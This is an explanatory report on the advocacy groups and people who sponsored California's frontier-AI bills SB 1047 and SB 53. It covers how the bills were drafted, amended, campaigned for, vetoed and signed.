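# The groups and leaders who sponsored California's SB 1047 and SB 53

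## Who sponsored the two bills, and what does a sponsor do in California?

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both Senate Bill 1047 and Senate Bill 53 to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. SB 1047 would have required their developers to test for and guard against catastrophic harms, such as help with a weapon that causes mass casualties. The Legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. SB 53 is narrower. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they test for and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

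Four advocacy groups helped shape these bills and campaigned for them. Californians call such a group a bill's sponsor, which confuses outsiders because in Congress the sponsor is the legislator who introduces the bill. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* uses "author" for the member who introduces a measure and defines a "sponsor" as the legislator, private individual or group "who develops a measure and advocates its passage". Even insiders use "sponsor" in both senses. Sneha Revanur, whose group Encode sponsored both bills, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in 2026 that Encode had been a "cosponsor", and moments later called Wiener, the bills' author, "our bill sponsor".

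A bill's author formally controls it. The author takes it up on the floor of the chamber where it began, can propose amendments and can drop it. Outside sponsors have none of these powers. The Legislative Counsel, the Legislature's legal office, produces the official text, so a group's wording needs a willing author before it can become a bill.

Sponsors contribute labour and expertise to a bill. In 2015, *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*, a report by the public broadcaster KQED, found that sponsors drafted language, wrote talking points, led the testimony at hearings and lobbied for votes. "You are a partner along the way," a former lobbyist, Shaudi Falamaki Fulp, told the station. Nobody could say exactly when helping with a bill becomes sponsoring it. The California Labor Federation described sponsorship as close work with the author plus a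 public campaign, while the legislative director of a taxpayers' association said "we take ownership". Senator Jerry Hill introduced a bill on aircraft taxes after a meeting for which the airlines had drafted language, according to two people present. He did not label it a sponsored bill because, he said, he made the decisions on his own bills.

Revanur's account of the two AI bills fits the middle of that range. Encode was "in the room for a lot of those negotiations", she told 80,000 Hours, but many of the decisions were Wiener's. She has an interest in her group looking influential. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the sympathetic blog Astral Codex Ten, went further and credited the three co-sponsors with much of SB 1047's detail as well as its support.

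### A common practice with loose rules

Outside groups often develop bills this way in California. In *Groups as Lawmakers*, Kroeger (2022) reviewed the state's bill analyses from 1993 to 2014, which are summaries that legislative staff write before hearings and floor votes. She found that 40% of the bills introduced listed an outside sponsor, as did over 60% of those that became law. The sponsors included companies, campaign groups, cities and state agencies.

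Kroeger's evidence that sponsors get bills passed is decent but not decisive. In the *Supporting Information* to her article, she compared some 8,300 Assembly bills from 2009 to 2014 and found that sponsored bills were about 44 percentage points more likely to become law, after adjusting for features such as length and urgency. The gap was about 39 points when she matched sponsored bills with similar unsponsored ones. Much of that gap comes from bills sponsored by public bodies. For bills with at least one sponsor that was neither a state agency nor a municipality, the matched gap was about 21 points, which is the more relevant figure for advocacy groups like these four.

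Sponsors may not be the cause of even this smaller gap. Matching adjusts only for what a researcher can measure, and a group with limited staff will presumably pick ideas that look likely to pass and legislators who are good at passing bills. Kroeger did rule out the simpler explanation that sponsored bills pass merely because they have organized support. Among 2,700 Assembly bills from 2011–2012, sponsorship still predicted passage after she accounted for whether any group had registered support or opposition.

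California law does not require legislators to name a bill's sponsor. Legislators volunteer the names that appear in staff analyses, and Kroeger argues that the norm of doing so is strong. Her best evidence is that legislators have named sponsors they might have preferred to hide: the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds on a bill in the 2001–2002 session, and two sham companies that the FBI invented for a corruption sting in the late 1980s. She also tested whether the link between sponsorship and passage would survive if groups kept their names off bills they expected to fail. She relabelled random batches of failed, unsponsored bills as sponsored, and the link disappeared only when she relabelled half of them.

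KQED's reporters, who were more sceptical, counted listed sponsors on just 15% of bills in 2013–2014, compared with the 39% that the *San Jose Mercury News* had found for 2007–2008. A legislative chief of staff told them that people in the Capitol learned to stop identifying so many sponsors after the newspaper's critical coverage in 2010. Kroeger's 40% is an average over two decades, so it could be consistent with a late drop, though differences in method could also explain part of the gap. Both of her examples of awkward disclosure date from before 2010, so the norm of disclosing sponsors may well have weakened since.

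Legislative records name the sponsors of both of Wiener's bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for an April hearing, names three co-sponsors. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a floor analysis of the later bill, lists three names under the heading "Source", including two of the SB 1047 co-sponsors.

| Group | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
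|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sponsor | – |
| Encode (formerly Encode Justice) | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Economic Security California Action | Sponsor | Sponsor |
| Secure AI Project | – | Sponsor |

### The four groups

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research nonprofit led by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. CAIS is best known for organizing a one-sentence statement in 2023, in which hundreds of experts and industry leaders called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It cited the same worry when it told the Senate Judiciary Committee why it backed SB 1047. It said that the next generation of models might have dangerous new capabilities, and that independent testers no longer thought it obvious that such models could not copy themselves or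 cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks was one of the bill's chief backers. Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, reported for the news site Semafor that the bill was also motivated by fear that a second Trump presidency would undo federal work on AI safety. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer, and Thomas Woodside, a policy analyst, both worked at the Action Fund in this period.

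Hendrycks was still executive director in June 2026, when CAIS hired a president from Elon Musk's company xAI, where Hendrycks had been a safety adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) also announced a new institute in Washington to work with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. The Action Fund has its own director, Varun Krovi, a former congressional chief of staff. As of November 2026, he was the only person listed on the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* page.

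Revanur founded Encode in July 2020, at 15, as a youth movement called Encode Justice. At the time, she worried that courts and other institutions would hand decisions to AI systems that were not good enough to make them. Friends tried to persuade her that very capable AI was the larger danger, without much success. She told 80,000 Hours that using ChatGPT, which came out during her first year at Stanford, changed her mind. "Now what freaks me out more", she said, is that society is underestimating what AI will be able to do.

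Encode changed along with Revanur. It had relied on unpaid volunteers of high-school and college age, and she found it hard to turn their enthusiasm into political results. By 2026 it had become a professional team of ten that builds coalitions from groups that already hold firm views. In 2024 it made a moderate case for SB 1047, arguing that the bill would cover only models that cost at least $100 million to develop, none of which was yet public, and would make the leading companies' own best practices mandatory. Sunny Gandhi, who has a computer science degree and had worked in technical roles at NASA and Deloitte, was vice president of political affairs during that campaign. According to Encode, Revanur is now president, Gandhi and Adam Billen are co-executive directors, and Calvin is general counsel and vice president of state affairs.

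Economic Security California Action's background was in economic policy. It is the California arm of a national group, Economic Security Project Action, and some documents on SB 1047 use the national group's name instead. Teri Olle directed the California group during both campaigns. In 2024 it wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee about market power and said little about catastrophe. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, two of the most expensive things an AI company needs, and could favour some customers over others because they also owned businesses up and down the supply chain. The version of SB 1047 at the time would have required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish their prices and banned them from discriminating between customers.

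Both bills also included CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers, startups and public bodies. The sponsors' press release on SB 53, which Encode published, includes a statement calling it "a public option for cloud computing". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists CalCompute in its summary of the bill, but not the pricing rules. CalCompute's inclusion in SB 53 probably helps to explain why a group with little history in AI safety stayed for the second campaign.

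The Secure AI Project did not exist during most of the fight over SB 1047. In February 2025, Nick Beckstead wrote on his personal page, *About Me* (2025), that he had "recently" founded it. He has a doctorate in philosophy and was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2014 he joined the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he managed grants in areas including AI safety. He then ran another philanthropic venture, the Future Fund, and later became policy lead at CAIS. His co-founder is Woodside. Before joining the Action Fund, Woodside studied computer science at Yale and wrote technical explainers for policymakers at a Georgetown University research centre.

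Woodside, a senior policy adviser at the Secure AI Project, became a lead advocate for SB 53. In the sponsors' press release, he presented it as a transparency measure in line with the advice of an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto. The Secure AI Project's goals go beyond transparency, though. Its chief executive, Beckstead, endorsed Tom Steyer for governor in the 2026 race. In the campaign's *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*, he praised Steyer's commitment to minimum safety standards and to mandatory safety testing before a model goes on sale, neither of which is in SB 53.

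### From one campaign to the next

The second coalition replaced one member of the first, but the people overlapped more than the table shows, because several who had worked on AI policy at CAIS or its Action Fund in 2024 had new employers by 2025. Calvin went to Encode and was working there on SB 53 by the summer of 2025. Woodside is the clearest case of continuity. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast episode about the making of SB 1047, introduces him as an Action Fund analyst alongside Gandhi of Encode Justice, and The Intelligence Horizon's *What SB 53 Actually Does and What Comes Next in AI Policy* features him as a co-founder of the Secure AI Project. Beckstead moved from CAIS to lead the Secure AI Project.

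Encode has kept hiring from the same small circle. Brian McGrail, its senior policy counsel, is another former Action Fund employee. Seve Christian, its director of California policy, came from the Legislature, where Christian was the lead staffer on SB 53, the law Encode helped develop. Such moves are common in state politics and help a small organization retain expertise, but they also mean that the four sponsors are less separate as sources of support for regulation than they appear.

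It is unclear why the Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53, and no public explanation from the fund, CAIS or Wiener has been found. Opposition to the bill seems unlikely, since CAIS wrote in the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature* that Newsom was more likely to sign it than SB 1047 because it imposed only transparency requirements. Calvin and Woodside had left the fund and may have taken the California work with them. Another plausible explanation is the fund's current priorities, which it gives as chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware, malicious use and international cooperation. These are mostly federal rather than state matters.

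## How did the sponsors help write SB 1047, and why was it vetoed?

According to the sponsors, Wiener wanted a bill on advanced AI before any of them joined him. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's lawyer on the bill, told 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that the senator became interested by talking to people in San Francisco, where AI risk often came up at social gatherings. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says one of his ex-girlfriends once explained the problem to Wiener at the senator's office.

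In September 2023 Wiener put forward SB 294, an intent bill, which states what a legislator means to regulate without the detailed rules. Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* describes it as California's first proposed AI legislation of this kind. He then approached the three future sponsors for help turning it into a full bill. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast episode from May 2024, Calvin said that CAIS had created one of them, the Action Fund, partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept contacting it and a charity could not do as much direct policy work.

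Senator Scott Wiener introduced the detailed bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, already included endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, and from startup founders and two former defence officials.

### Who drafted it?

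Calvin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the three groups put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. He said they supplied technical advice and wording for amendments, while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, became one of the bill's best-known critics. He saw the groups' role differently, writing in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that CAIS and Hendrycks had drafted the bill "in all but name".

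Both accounts have the sponsors supplying text, but they differ over who was in charge. Ball points to CAIS's funding, the origin of the Action Fund, and Wiener's earlier work on housing with groups that shared a donor with CAIS. These ties could explain why Wiener trusted CAIS, but they do not show who wrote any particular clause. Calvin had first-hand knowledge, but he also had a reason to play down his group's influence while critics were calling the bill the work of a fringe movement. Wiener later said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, which is slightly at odds with the idea that his office was in control.

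Outsiders cannot tell who wrote each line of the February version without the working drafts, but the sponsors probably wrote much of its technical language. Ball's claim fits the later versions less well, because legislative committees and at least one AI company changed them substantially. The claim also leaves out Economic Security California Action, whose concerns about market power had little to do with Hendrycks.

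### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from June, estimated that this computing threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. Under the August version, anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning (further training) such a model took over responsibility for it from the original developer.

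The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

CalMatters' *SB 1047*, which reproduces the Legislature's summaries of successive versions of the bill, sets out the duties in the final text. The bill required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model and to be able to shut the model down promptly. They could not release it if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. From 2026, they also had to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill allowed the state attorney general to see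 the unredacted protocol, receive reports of safety incidents and sue developers. It barred retaliation against employees who reported violations to the state. It also required companies that rented out large computing clusters to check whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

Calvin presented all this as modest. He said that companies had already made similar promises to the White House, and that existing negligence law might well make them liable for a catastrophe anyway. The bill went further than voluntary promises in one important way, by banning the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

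### What changed, and who asked for it

The first big round of changes came in June from the Assembly privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and it made the bill stricter in several ways. Under the earlier version, developers could have avoided most duties by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers had to decide this before they could train and test the model. The committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption. It also made audits mandatory and put a five-member board in charge of the Frontier Model Division, the new regulator that the bill would have created. But it eased the bill for open-source developers, who publish their models for others to run and modify, by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

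In August the Legislature cut the bill back. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had offered to support it in exchange for amendments. One of its concerns was that California might not find the money and technical staff to run the Division, the proposed new regulator, well. The Legislature dropped the Division, although Calvin said that the state's budget deficit was another reason for doing so. The amended bill gave some of the Division's functions to an existing agency and kept the board.

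That month, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, Calvin said that Wiener's office, the sponsors and committee staff had adopted "a good fraction" of Anthropic's requests. Two other changes came out of the same process, though he did not say whether Anthropic had asked for either. Developers would send the attorney general an ordinary statement instead of certifying their compliance under penalty of perjury. They would also have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, the usual standard in negligence law, instead of providing the "reasonable assurance" that earlier versions had required. Opponents had used the perjury clause to argue that startup founders could go to prison. That was far-fetched, because perjury means lying on purpose and few startups spend $100 million training a model.

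The August amendments also set back Economic Security California Action. They removed the rules on transparent pricing and discrimination by cloud companies. They also scaled back CalCompute, which Olle had praised when Wiener introduced the bill. Instead of commissioning a computing cluster, the state would create a group to plan one, and only if a future budget paid for it. Not every change favored the companies, though. The amendments moved the first audits up from 2028 to 2026.

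These concessions partly won over one major developer, Anthropic. It wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. OpenAI opposed the bill. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the opposition seemed to get louder as the bill got weaker.

### Building a coalition

In June the bill had about three dozen registered supporters besides its sponsors, mostly AI safety groups, startups and small investors. The main exceptions were the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the Latino Community Foundation. By September the list was far broader. The sponsors' joint press release on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists more than 70 academics, 120 employees of leading AI companies, 100 youth leaders and 180 artists as supporters, along with several large unions and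 the National Organization for Women. It also reports over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September.

Each group answered a different objection. Hinton and Bengio made it harder to dismiss catastrophic risk as science fiction, and the employees could speak about the companies from the inside. Elon Musk's support weakened the claim that the bill was an attack on technology, since he owned an AI company and was at odds with California Democrats. Alexander guesses that Hendrycks, as an adviser to xAI, helped win that endorsement. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, brought famous names, and according to Ball, Encode recruited more than a hundred of the union's members.

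Encode also publicly challenged members of Congress. On 15 August eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Zoe Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They wrote that it created risks for the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit", as Government Technology reported. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed it. Gandhi replied to all nine on Encode's behalf in *Setting the Record Straight*. He corrected some details, such as their claim that the bill would force developers to follow federal testing guidance, and told them to write a federal law if they disliked state ones. He also called it "frankly surprising" that members of a gridlocked Congress would obstruct a state, and asked them to retract their opposition. The reply may have rallied Encode's supporters, but it was unlikely to change the minds of nine senior politicians.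 Lofgren later praised the veto.

### What the public thought

Gandhi told the House Democrats that 77% of likely California voters supported the bill, and the sponsors repeated that figure after the veto. They did not name the pollster or give the question either time. The wording matters because polls taken within about two months of each other gave opposite results.

| Poll in 2024 | What the question told voters | Support | Oppose |
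|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Companies would test for safety and be liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, August | Small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines; companies might leave the state | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | Developers would face safety rules, audits, a new state board and lawsuits; arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

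*SB 1047 Survey* (2024), from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, gives the July question. Two more AIPI polls in August found 65% and 70% support. The Chamber, a leading opponent of the bill, asked a worse question than AIPI did, because it warned of ruinous fines for small startups when the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Wiener told The American Prospect that the Chamber's question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

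The September poll is the best evidence, because a supporter and an opponent of the bill agreed on the wording. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports a survey of 1,018 likely voters, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported the bill. But support was softer than the headline suggests, since its lead over opposition fell from 37 points to 15 when another question named prominent people and groups on each side. Many respondents had probably never heard of the bill before the survey, so the governor had little reason to fear a backlash if he vetoed it.

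### The votes and the case against

Legislators strongly supported the bill. The Senate first passed it 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted it 30–9 the next day. Wikipedia gives both August totals, and FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, also lists 48 ayes in the Assembly roll call. Fortune (2024) reported an Assembly vote of 41–9, while Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. These counts were probably taken before the Assembly finalized its roll call.

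Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did trade associations and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Calvin called perhaps the loudest opponent. Their most serious argument was about open models. Lofgren warned Wiener that developers would stop releasing these models if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. Wiener answered, in the Carnegie Endowment's (2024) summary, that the $10 million fine-tuning threshold and the narrower shutdown duty already met the open-source community's concerns. His point about the shutdown duty was good, and Calvin was right that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had misdescribed that duty in her published criticism. But because $10 million buys a lot of fine-tuning, a company that released a large open model would still have been responsible for most modified versions of it, including ones whose safeguards someone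 had removed.

More broadly, Ball objected to creating an AI regulator at all. He argued on the podcast in May that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that the United States has no department policing how people use electricity. He expected industries that wanted to keep AI out to use a central regulator for that purpose, and preferred to let existing agencies handle AI within their own fields. Removing the Frontier Model Division from the bill presumably eased this worry, but an agency would still have issued guidance and rules for auditors.

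Other critics said that the bill would drive companies away or protect the biggest ones from competition. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that three of the biggest opposed the bill. On the economic damage, Alexander pointed out that four large AI-related stocks rose by about 0.5% on average after the veto, the same as the Nasdaq index, even though prediction markets had earlier given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law. Investors in Nvidia and Microsoft apparently did not expect the bill to do those companies much harm. The stock prices are weaker evidence about small companies that depend on open models.

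### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it too strict, because it applied the same standards to a large model's most basic functions as to its use in high-risk settings. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might need to act alone, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

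Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had offered none of this input while there was time to use it. The veto message consistently favors regulating AI according to how people use it. That approach works reasonably well for something like a hiring tool but badly for the harms SB 1047 addressed, as Alexander argued, because a terrorist who adapts a model to build a weapon will not follow California's rules on high-risk uses. The developer is the only party the state can realistically regulate. Newsom was right that the bill left out small models, and even its provision for updating the definition of a covered model kept the $100 million minimum, but the veto left small models unregulated too.

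The sponsors explained the veto differently. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Olle blamed "the deep pocketed tech industry", and Calvin called the veto a gamble with public safety. Alexander pointed to Ron Conway, an investor who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election and who apparently lobbied against the bill. He suggested that something similar applied to the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan.

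This is inference, because Alexander relied on anonymous supporters of the bill, did not claim that any had seen a donor change Newsom's mind, and admitted that he did not fully understand why Conway cared. The evidence that Newsom was listening to the bill's critics is firmer. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named Li first among the experts who would help the state develop AI guardrails. Astral Codex Ten also quotes a report that Andreessen Horowitz had backed Li's startup. But Newsom could have chosen her because he found her arguments convincing, and senior members of his own party had also asked for a veto. Industry pressure probably made the decision easier, but nothing public shows whether it was decisive.

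### Should the sponsors have found different allies?

After the veto, some of the bill's supporters talked about joining forces with unions and other critics of the tech industry to pass something much broader. Ball warned them against what he called an "unholy alliance". He wrote that the actors Encode had recruited knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it, and that they backed the bill because they disliked AI in general. Ball thought that most people in AI safety were optimistic about technology, and that the movement would become another left-wing cause if it kept building coalitions this way. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency, audits and whistleblower protection, and looking for agreement on one of them.

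Alexander replied that SB 1047 had already been the compromise. He said its authors had watered it down, and the big companies had ignored the concessions and misrepresented what was left. He thought it was up to Ball to show that a slightly weaker bill would win over some opponents. He added that allies did not have to agree about everything, and that safety advocates should take the better deal, whether from Ball's side or from the left.

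Ball was probably right about many of the actors. By Alexander's own description, SAG-AFTRA's letter to the governor focused on AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs, neither of which SB 1047 addressed. Alexander's scepticism about compromise also fits how OpenAI behaved in August, but it doesn't fit Anthropic, which began the summer neutral, asked for specific changes, got many of them, and ended up saying the bill was worth having.

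## How did SB 53 become law, and what did its sponsors concede?

Wiener began again with a much smaller bill, SB 53, which he introduced on 7 January 2025. He had amended it twice by April, when the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) analysed it. At that point the bill protected employees of frontier developers who reported catastrophic risks, and it created a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047.

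The sponsors and their allies argued that AI researchers would probably be the first to know if a product threatened public safety, but that their contracts might stop them from saying so. The committee received no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a legislative tracking page. The vote is weak evidence of support for the eventual law, because the bill did not yet require companies to publish anything about how they managed risk.

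### The July expansion

On 17 June the expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025). The group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose their safety practices and outsiders can check them. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had publicly criticised SB 1047.

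The report did not endorse any bill, but Senator Scott Wiener based one on it. In a 9 July press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he announced that the largest developers would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and report serious incidents to the state attorney general within 15 days.

A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) made the bill stricter, as it had done with SB 1047. In its July analysis, the committee added yearly independent audits, which would start in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. It also required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but not to have that ability. To spare startups, it limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

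### The September concessions

The Assembly then weakened the bill in two rounds, the second on 5 September, a week before its final vote. The committee's September analysis says the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. These were the main changes.

| Provision | Summer 2025 | Final law | Who sought the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Unknown |
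| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Unclear, though OpenAI opposed audits at the time, according to 80,000 Hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees in safety roles | AI companies, according to Encode |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries for the state | Industry wanted to drop this coverage altogether, according to Encode |
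| Theft of model weights, the numbers that make a model work | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Unknown |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million | Unknown |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general could make them | State technology department advises the Legislature | Unknown |
| Local rules on frontier models | Allowed | Preempted | Unknown |

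Much about the changes to SB 53 remains unknown because Wiener's office declined to say who had asked for which edit, and Wiener said he could not remember many of the details. His spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the discussions. He said that Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had talked to TechNet, an industry association. Severiano Christian, one of the aides the outlet later asked about the changes, did not reply and now works for Encode.

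Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the sponsors had to negotiate away the audits. Gandhi defended the narrower whistleblower clause to the San Francisco Public Press, even though it had weakened his own group's bill. He said that if too many people qualified for the protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that Encode took the labs' worries about trade secrets seriously.

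Business groups did not get everything they wanted. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association asked for at least 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty, and called even $1 million excessive for a paperwork error. They also objected that the revenue threshold left out small companies with dangerous models, such as China's DeepSeek. The working group had made the same point, but it was an odd complaint from the Chamber, which had warned voters in a 2024 poll about fines for small startups.

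At least one late change made the bill stricter. In July, the bill defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Bauer-Kahan, the privacy committee's chair, asked Wiener at a hearing where the figure of 100 came from, and the figure in the final text is 50.

### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have four main duties:

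- They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
- When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and the part that outside evaluators played.
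- They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.
- They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, and they must give those staff an anonymous internal channel.

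Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but their transparency reports need to include only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses.

SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety for models. A company could comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it. The law omits SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its mandatory audits and its shutdown requirement. It also omits the attorney general's right to read the unredacted safety protocol, so companies can keep redacted trade secrets from the state. Still, it legally requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, whereas the companies' earlier promises were voluntary.

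### How the sponsors won support

The sponsors' public statements suggest a rough division of labour. Olle made the case for CalCompute. Woodside explained the technical provisions, telling the San Francisco Public Press that transparency was "evidence-generating policy" that would help the state target later rules. Encode recruited allies and, by Revanur's account, fought to keep the bill's coverage of models that companies use internally.

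Revanur regards the coverage of internal use as proof that safety specialists need to take part in negotiations. A company's most capable models are often unreleased, so a law covering only released models would miss them. The July text already covered internal use, which fits her claim that the sponsors' achievement was to stop industry from removing it. But nobody outside the negotiations has confirmed how much credit Encode deserves.

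Anthropic formally endorsed SB 53, which it had not done for SB 1047. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It said the bill would formalize what Anthropic and several competitors already did, and stop them from cutting back on safety to keep up with one another. Anthropic risked little by endorsing the bill, since it expected to change few of its own practices and its less careful rivals would have to catch up. The endorsement still helped the sponsors, because it made it hard to argue that no frontier company could accept the bill.

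The registered supporters in September also included the University of California, SEIU California and the state's main labour federation. CalCompute may have helped win their support, because the law favours housing it at the university and gives labour organizations three of the consortium's 14 seats. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union that had campaigned for SB 1047, was not on the list.

While the bill was on Newsom's desk, Encode and the youth group Design It For Us sent him a letter signed by 23 organizations, many of them concerned with children's safety online. In the letter, published by Encode AI (2025), they argued that policymakers had failed to foresee the harms of social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. They suggested that with such a law, whistleblowers like Frances Haugen, who worked at Facebook, could have come forward years earlier. The comparison was a stretch,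 because SB 53 protects people who report catastrophic risks and breaches of its own rules, and most of the harm social media does to children is neither. But it gave child-safety groups a reason to care about a bill that was mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### Why did Newsom sign it?

The Assembly passed the final text 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to it 29–8 the next day. The San Francisco Public Press reported the Assembly vote as 57–7, probably from an early count. Support in the Assembly had grown since SB 1047, but the Senate's vote was almost the same as the year before. Legislators had been willing to regulate frontier AI in 2024 too, but the governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

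SB 53's narrower text was probably the main reason it became law. SB 1047 had drawn 165 registered opponents, while the September analysis of SB 53 lists nine, four of which would have dropped their opposition if the Legislature had amended the bill further. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* gives the same explanation in its headline. But in August, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to align California's rules with national standards, and Revanur says it was privately lobbying against the bill. The final law partly meets OpenAI's request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of some state requirements.

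Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024 are less helpful in explaining why SB 53 became law. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. SB 53 does the same, and adds a revenue threshold that his own experts had cautioned against.

Those experts made the bill easier to sign. Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) includes a statement from the working group's three leaders, who said that the law moved California towards the principles in their report. The group had also recommended outside assessment of developers and broad whistleblower protection, but industry disliked both, and the September amendments dropped the outside assessment and narrowed the whistleblower protection. Newsom's office had helped to negotiate the text,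 which made a veto less likely. Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation", a year after complaining that the same office had offered no input on SB 1047.

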